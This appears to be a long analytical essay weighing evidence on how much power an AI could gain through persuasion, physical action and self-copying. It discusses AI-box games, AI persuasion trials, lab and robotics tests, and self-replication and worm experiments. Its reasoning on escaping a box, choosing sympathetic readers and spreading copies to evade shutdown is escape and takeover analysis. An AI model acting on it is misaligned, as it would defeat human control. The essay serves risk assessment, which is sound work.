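Kokotajlo denies that he picked his examples to suit his argument. He had thought of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a third case from the same period would exist, and found Albuquerque by searching. That is better than choosing all three in advance, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out the failures. When somebody at his talk asked about them, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and died out. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate would be between one in seven and one in four. It would be higher if smaller conquests were counted, and lower if some failures have been forgotten.

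Some of the failures had every advantage that Kokotajlo mentions. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 600 people on an expedition to Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico City, in 1536. Hernando de Soto had relevant experience from fighting alongside Pizarro in Peru. The National Park Service's *Hernando de Soto* reports that he landed in Florida in 1539 with 600 men and 300 horses, more than three times as many men as Pizarro had. According to his biography in World History Encyclopedia, he died beside the Mississippi three years later without finding the golden cities he sought. Neither man found an empire with a ruler to capture and resentful subjects to recruit.

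Conquests like those of Cortés and Pizarro therefore show that a small force can bring down an empire, but not how often this would happen. Kokotajlo himself says that the conquistadors were nearly wiped out several times. Fame distorts the record of preachers and writers even more. Historians know about Savonarola because he briefly dominated a rich city, while many other friars preached repentance in Italian towns without changing anything.

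## Experiments on how far text changes what people believe and do

Experiments on persuasion are the most direct test of how powerful a boxed AI would be, because such an AI can affect the world only through what its readers believe and do. Experimenters can also count the failed attempts at persuasion, while historians mostly remember the preachers who succeeded.

### The box games

Yudkowsky tried an early version of this test in 2002. Some people had told him that even an AI far more intelligent than its keepers would be safe if it could only exchange text with them, since they could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI while one of them played the gatekeeper. The two talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky agreed to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end.

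Yudkowsky wrote down full rules after those two games. The player acting as the AI may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper really decides to let the AI out, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking, can't consult friends, and must accept the other player's word about the result of any test. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

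Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, as he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible*. The AI Alignment Forum also lists 26 games run by Justin Corwin and one game between two other players, which has a published log.

Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the games had been randomly chosen. But Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who supported boxing AIs and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That makes a win more surprising, but the gatekeepers had volunteered for a game in which letting the "AI" out did no harm. Since his transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper would have released a real AI or just found the game interesting. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At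 most, his wins suggest that a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor safeguard. A real laboratory could use several gatekeepers, let them check the AI's claims, and send them home to think.

### Conspiracy beliefs and personalised debates

Randomised trials are much better evidence. Researchers typically assign some people at random to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them, and others to have a neutral conversation. Participants then rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average ratings.

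In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for about eight minutes, while a comparison group talked with the model about something else. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, follow-ups after ten days and two months showed no sign that the effect was fading. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated the theory extremely important to their worldview.

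These figures come from the original paper, before its data were corrected. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months.

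*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people by having 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received personal details about the participant. When the AI and the humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this as an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement, which sounds larger but is the same result, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81. In an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without the personal details had a smaller advantage, which could easily have been chance.

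Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found AIs about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied a lot with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### What makes a model more persuasive

If superior intelligence gave an AI great power over its readers, more capable models should be much more persuasive than weaker ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had none. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

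Larger models did somewhat better, and each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a 10-point gain would take roughly two million times as much compute. But compute isn't the same as intelligence, and developers can improve a model in other ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the main training run.

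Training aimed at persuasion also made AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used past conversations to train a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the reader most. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. So an AI may be quite persuasive without being very intelligent.

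Personal details about the reader added less than 1 point, which counts against the idea that an AI's strength lies in understanding each person. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to provide facts and evidence also made the strongest models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

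About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. That is a substantial share, but the change in conspiracy beliefs was more durable.

### AI against champion debaters

The 2025 trials compared AI with silence or small talk, and many earlier comparisons with people used ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed a British policy for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

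| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Any improvement was small and may have been due to chance. No individual human persuader, coached or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

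The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit reduced the number of factual claims in its conversations from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Readers' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was wrong.

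These results are stronger evidence for an AI's advantage in speed and numbers than for a superhuman grasp of psychology. People may also be able to catch up somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers, as a campaign office could. In spoken conversation an AI would lose much of its advantage in speed, though it might gain other advantages.

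In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

The debaters' trial included a further experiment that tested whether people would give up money, rather than just change a rating on a screen. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers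 had no detectable effect on what people gave.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The study involved 14,779 British adults. To sign, they had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI's persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The most successful set of instructions given to the AI, which combined several methods, raised it by 23.7 points.

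However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, although each comparison included only 8 to 15 versions, too few to rule out a modest correlation. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already supported it.

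To be released by a keeper who opposes it, a boxed AI would have to change the keeper's mind and then get them to act. The trials suggest that these are separate problems, so an AI that can choose among many readers may do better to look for someone who already sympathises and only needs to be persuaded to act.

### What a few points mean

The lasting shift of 1.9 points is an average. It could mean that every reader moved by about that much, so that someone who had rated a policy at 50 out of 100 would now rate it at about 52 and probably wouldn't notice. It could also mean that 19 readers in 20 didn't change at all and the other moved by 38 points. The difference would matter a great deal to an AI that needed to control a particular person.

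A small average shift in readers' opinions can decide a close vote. Suppose a million readers' opinions of a policy follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25 points. An immediate shift of 12.9 points would move about 200,000 of them from opposing the policy to supporting it. After the shift had faded to 1.9 points, about 30,000 of those who switched would still support it. In a referendum among these readers, that would change the margin by 60,000 votes, or 6 percentage points.

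This assumes that all one million people talk with the AI for 15 minutes. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in *Science*, reports that in real life only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. At that rate, an AI that approached a million people would hold about 9,000 conversations, and fewer than 300 people would still have switched sides months later. Getting people to talk would be the bottleneck, though less so for a chatbot they already use every day. No trial has yet established whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

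### What the trials leave out

Most of these conversations were between strangers and lasted less than 15 minutes. People may trust an adviser they have known for months far more. An AI's arguments might therefore fail against a friend's advice, but a chatbot that someone has relied on for a year might itself become the trusted adviser, especially since some users grow attached to chatbots.

The experiments also leave out payment. Employers get people to do tedious and unpleasant work by paying them, so an AI that could pay people would need much less persuasion. A boxed AI could only promise money, or help a reader to earn it. The experiments leave out threats and blackmail too, because researchers can't ethically use them on participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from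 manipulation, which deceives them. Many of the models' claims were false, but none of the trials tested a sustained deception, such as a false identity kept up for months. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, and thinks that today's AIs probably don't outdo professionals in the real world. Tadepalli finds no sign of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory.

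The participants had little reason to be on guard. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not protect people much, since the conspiracy believers knew this and changed their minds anyway. A keeper would have more reason to be wary, knowing that the AI might want to escape and might lie to do so. Only the box games put people in that position, and they were role-play.

In the trials, researchers also chose the AI's goal. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when they aren't given such a goal. Five leading models gave simulated users donation advice that matched the models' own consistent preferences, without being told to act on them. Advice can therefore lean in a direction that no person chose. But the users weren't real, and the same models showed no such bias in their performance on complex agentic tasks.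 Giving biased advice is also very different from studying one person for months to get something from them.

The evidence base is also fairly narrow. The three large studies from 2025 and 2026 share a lead author, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in all of them. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports a total of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The samples are large and the main experiments were well designed, but most participants were people in Britain whom the researchers paid for their attention.

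### One reader or a million

The trials are relevant to two levels of access, text to a few readers and text to the public. They are evidence against the simplest version of claim 1, that text from an AI hardly affects anyone, because a short conversation can change opinions and get people to sign petitions or give away small sums. But so far they are much better evidence that an AI can have a small effect on many people than that it can control a chosen person. Even immediately after talking with the AI, about half of those who had opposed a policy still didn't support it, and agreeing with a policy is far easier than breaking an employer's rules.

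An AI with a large audience might be able to cause serious harm without being able to control any particular person. Suppose one reader in a thousand would do something seriously harmful because an AI asked. An AI with five readers would have about a 0.5% chance of reaching such a person, while one with a million readers would reach about a thousand of them. Nobody has measured the rate, and researchers could hardly do so ethically. But if it is above zero, audience size may matter more than a small increase in persuasiveness.

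## Tests of AI acting on the physical world

How much power an AI gains from physical action depends on the skill of the people helping it and the machines it can control. Good instructions may not be enough for a willing helper to grow cells or repair an engine, because much of what a skilled worker knows is hard to put into words. An AI could get around this by operating machines itself, but only if suitable machines exist and it can control them well.

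### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease.

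About half of the participants could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

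Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could have been due to chance (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

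AI helps novices much more when they can do the whole task at a keyboard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. This study and the Active Site trial used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that novices often fail to put good advice into practice in the laboratory. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that a novice may not notice.

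So a boxed AI in mid-2025 could probably have given an untrained reader only modest help with work of this kind. Outside the trial, the reader would also have had to find a laboratory and buy the materials, which Active Site supplied. But models have improved since, and an AI that could choose its readers might look for a trained biologist. Participants also decided for themselves when to ask for help, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected each mistake might do considerably better.

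### A model that designs experiments for robots

Automated laboratories remove the need for a skilled person to carry out at least some tasks by hand. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that language models reduce how much specialized software such a laboratory needs, but also make reliability more important. When a model controls machines, its mistakes can damage equipment or create a hazard, as well as mislead a reader.

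In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making a protein with ingredients taken from cells rather than with living cells. GPT-5 specified the contents of plates with 384 tiny wells. Robots filled the wells, kept them warm and measured how much protein each one produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next set of plates.

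In six rounds over six months, the robots tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 designed the first round from what it had learned in training, and the lowest cost fell in every later round. This shows that physical action gives an AI information it couldn't have worked out by thinking.

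People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. They wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and changed some solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. They also bought extra ingredients GPT-5 proposed and tested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes. The $422 figure comes from those hand tests.

Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, and the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. It's therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. A comparison with an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots would have helped, but the experiment didn't include one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that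 the results cover one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee the work.

GPT-5 had very limited access to the robots. It could fill in a digital form describing each plate, and a checking program rejected any design that the robots couldn't run. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had made room for other ingredients by changing a volume that was supposed to stay fixed, and the team tightened the check to prevent this. The mistake wasted a plate, but a similar mistake in a chemical plant could be much more serious, so the design of the form matters as well as the quality of the model.

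### Faster thinking and slow tests

The mixtures in Ginkgo's laboratory usually needed 20 hours to react, so the six rounds would have taken only five days of reaction time if all the plates in each round had reacted at the same time. The project took six months, so most of the time presumably went on preparation, other work and waiting for machines. Some of these delays are much easier to shorten than a chemical reaction.

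Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining delays matter. Suppose a project needs 10 months of thinking and 10 months of physical tests, and that neither can overlap with the other. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people would finish in

10/100 + 10 = 10.1 months

The project originally took 20 months, so thinking 100 times faster makes it only about twice as fast. Now suppose that better planning also halves the time needed for tests:

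10/100 + 5 = 5.1 months

| Speed of thinking | Months of tests | Total months | Speedup of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 times human | 10 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 100 times human | 10 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times human | 10 | 10.01 | 2.0 |
| 100 times human | 5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 times human | 1 | 1.1 | 18 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves less than three days. At those speeds, an AI gains far more by needing fewer tests. For example, if one of 16 parts is faulty, an engineer may need 15 tests to find it by testing one part at a time, but only four if the parts can be tested in groups, because each test then rules out half of the remaining parts.

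More equipment can also help. Ten laboratories can do ten one-month tests in a month, but not if each test depends on the result of the one before. The number of machines an AI controls therefore partly determines how much it is limited by the speed of the outside world, which Amodei lists among the limits on intelligence.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic has tested how well its models can operate a machine they weren't built to control. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team using Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was connecting a computer to the robot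 and its sensors, which the other team managed only after a hint from the organisers.

At one point the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. People made this error, but an AI could make it too, and there may be no time to check a command once a robot is moving.

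In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks less than a year later with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the model its instructions and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took less than 10 minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the Claude team and 361 for the other team. The model the Claude team used in 2025 couldn't connect to the robot without human help.

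Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control where the ball went. The 2025 teams' programs had also failed at this, although people could do it with a hand-held controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

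A company ran this small test on its own product, with only two human teams for comparison. The results suggest that language models have become very good at the software side of robotics, but that delicate movement needing constant correction remains difficult. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably learn to fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software.

### Driverless cars

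Waymo has far more experience with AI moving heavy objects among people. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the record partly describes older versions.

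California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026. Three of them had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), freeway driving was available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. The cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

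The cars can be very safe in ordinary traffic and still handle an unusual situation badly, so a good average record is compatible with a ban. Waymo paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, but its cars kept entering construction zones even after it made changes. An AI that ran factories or power stations might have the same problem, and it would face many situations its developers hadn't tested.

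The ban also shows how easily people can take physical access away for now. The regulator only had to deal with Waymo, which needs permits and could stop the service itself. Waymo also has staff who help remotely when a car gets into difficulty. Driverless cars are good evidence that AI can control powerful machines safely most of the time, but they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to stop an AI that tried to keep control of the machines.

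### Humanoid robots

A driverless car can only drive, and a strong AI could presumably do more with robots that can use the tools, stairs and doors people use. Humanoid robots are the main attempt to build such machines. Fortune (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 of them in 2025. Most came from China, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

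Production has since grown quickly, though estimates differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure for China alone at more than 40,000. The sources may define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of the year was over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

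Most of these robots don't do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. About 19% served or guided customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together roughly 4,000 robots. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and similar places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

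Companies are starting to use humanoid robots in factories and warehouses for standardised jobs such as moving materials, sorting and inspection. Sales figures don't measure how often the robots succeed or how often a person has to step in. A useful measure would be the number of hours a robot can work without help in an unfamiliar factory, but manufacturers have more reason to publish sales figures.

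AI agents therefore far outnumber humanoid robots. Even the low end of Li and Bye's estimate, 33 million AI agents, is more than 800 times the number of humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Factories also have millions of ordinary robot arms, but most repeat a fixed set of movements. For now, an AI that needed a large physical workforce would have to rely on people.

### How quickly robots could multiply

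Kokotajlo expects this shortage to end soon after superintelligence arrives. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he argued that superintelligent AIs would quickly learn to control robots and that making enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. He thinks a company with such AIs could buy car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots need similar parts and materials. These robots would build more factories, which would make more robots. The interview's accompanying summary refers to a robot economy "in months".

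Kokotajlo thinks the process would begin with human workers. The AIs' owners would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. An AI would watch unskilled workers through their phones and tell them where each part goes, an arrangement in which Kokotajlo compares the worker to a "moist robot". The Active Site trial gives some reason for doubt, because access to AI didn't clearly help novices finish difficult physical work. But the trial tested molecular biology, which is probably harder than assembling a wall, and it used chatbots from 2025, while Kokotajlo is describing superintelligences that give continuous instructions.

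Kokotajlo suggests that, at the upper limit, a fully automated robot economy could double in size every few weeks, or possibly every few hours. He points out that grass doubles every few weeks using sunlight and a little water, and algae double within hours. This is a fair argument that physics allows very fast growth, but it doesn't show that anyone could design robots that grow like that, since a plant makes its own parts from air, water and soil, while building robots requires mines, refineries and chip factories.

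Market forecasters expect much slower growth. Counterpoint Research projects that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, to more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. The table shows how long it would take to go from 50,000 robots a year to 10 million at various growth rates. For comparison, the world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year.

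| Assumed growth | Time for yearly output to double | Time to reach 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's forecast rate | About 12 months | About 8 years |
| Counterpoint's projected rate for 2026 | About 7 months | Nearly 5 years |
| Kokotajlo's upper limit, taken as four weeks | 4 weeks | About 7 months |

The forecasts don't contradict Kokotajlo, because they assume ordinary companies selling to ordinary customers, without superintelligence or an emergency. The Second World War is a better guide to how quickly people can build factories and start production when they have to. Chrysler built a tank factory near Detroit and completed its first tank in April 1941, about seven months after construction began. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant the same spring, but the plant didn't complete its first aircraft until the autumn of 1942 or reach a rate of about one an hour until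 1944.

These examples make a build-up within one to three years seem plausible, even without superintelligence, if a government treats it as urgent and a good design already exists. Better planning might shorten that considerably. Doubling every few weeks from the start is much less plausible, because new factories need machine tools, and the firms that make those tools would have to expand first. Kokotajlo agrees that growth wouldn't begin at that speed.

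A build-up lasting a year or more would give people time to notice and object, as in Sotos's example of the radio transmitters. But Kokotajlo expects companies and governments to want the robots, since whoever had them first would gain a huge economic and military advantage. The AIs then wouldn't need to hide the factories, because people would be paying for them.

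## Experiments on AI copying itself

An AI that needed more robots would have to wait for factories to build them, but the world already has billions of computers. If an AI could copy itself onto some of them, it would have more workers, as in Karnofsky's estimate, and switching off one machine would no longer stop it.

Suppose the people searching for an AI have a 90% chance of finding any particular copy. If there are ten copies, the chance of finding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred copies, it is about 0.003%. This calculation assumes that finding one copy doesn't help find the rest, which favors the AI because copies of the same program tend to leave the same traces.

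### What a copy needs

A working copy needs the model's weights, a computer with enough memory to run them, electricity, and continued access to that computer. The owner of a hijacked machine pays for the electricity without knowing it, and can end the AI's access by switching the machine off, wiping it, or fixing the security flaw that let the AI in.

Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, because its developer has published them. An AI whose developer keeps the weights secret would first have to get them out of the developer's computers.

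A model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers in its weights), also affects how long it takes to copy. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The table shows how long models of different sizes would take to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, at one byte per parameter.

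| What the AI sends | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an agent | 50 kilobytes | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | 11 minutes |
| A model with 26 billion parameters | 26 gigabytes | 35 minutes |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 gigabytes | 4.6 days |

Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently copy itself, because it needs too much computing equipment.

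The first row of the table describes a kind of copy that is much easier to make. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that about 50 kilobytes of text define an agent built with software such as OpenClaw, which connects a language model to tools. The agent could copy that text almost anywhere, but each copy would still depend on a language model running elsewhere, and whoever runs that model could cut off the copy's access.

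### From another folder to another computer

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in five of its ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine of ten.

Critics replied that the task was easy. Each model started with a working installation of itself and had to get a second one running on the same computer, which took about 30 steps of ordinary file handling and programming. No copy reached another machine, so this wasn't the kind of self-copying that matters for survival. Critics also noted that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that a virus could carry a language model without requiring any skill from the model.

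*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on 201 tasks covering four of the skills needed to copy an AI across machines: acquiring resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing a copy, and keeping it running. None of the models could do everything, although they were improving at parts of it. According to the AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, the models were consistently good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines afterwards.

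In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an AI agent could break into another computer, install a model there and start it running, after which the new copy could attack the next machine. The researchers had given each target machine one of four kinds of security flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Within the previous year, the best results for the two companies' models had been 6% and 0%.

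However, Opus and GPT-5.4 installed a Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the models' weights secret. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one. The weaker model then has to make the next copy. When Palisade tested Qwen models copying their own weights, they succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. The best of these was also one of the smallest, with 27 billion parameters, and it ran on a single data-centre chip.

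Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concluded that a rogue AI might soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, so that nobody could shut it down. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, was less worried. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might be far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. This is a fair criticism of the success rates, but AI agents have also broken into real companies' systems, so some real targets must be poorly defended too.

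### A worm on 33 machines

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that used a language model to decide how to attack each target. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers had put a common security flaw on each machine.

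The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. In at least one run it reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps from the original. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. A worm can try again after a failed attack, so the share of machines it eventually reaches can be much higher than 37%.

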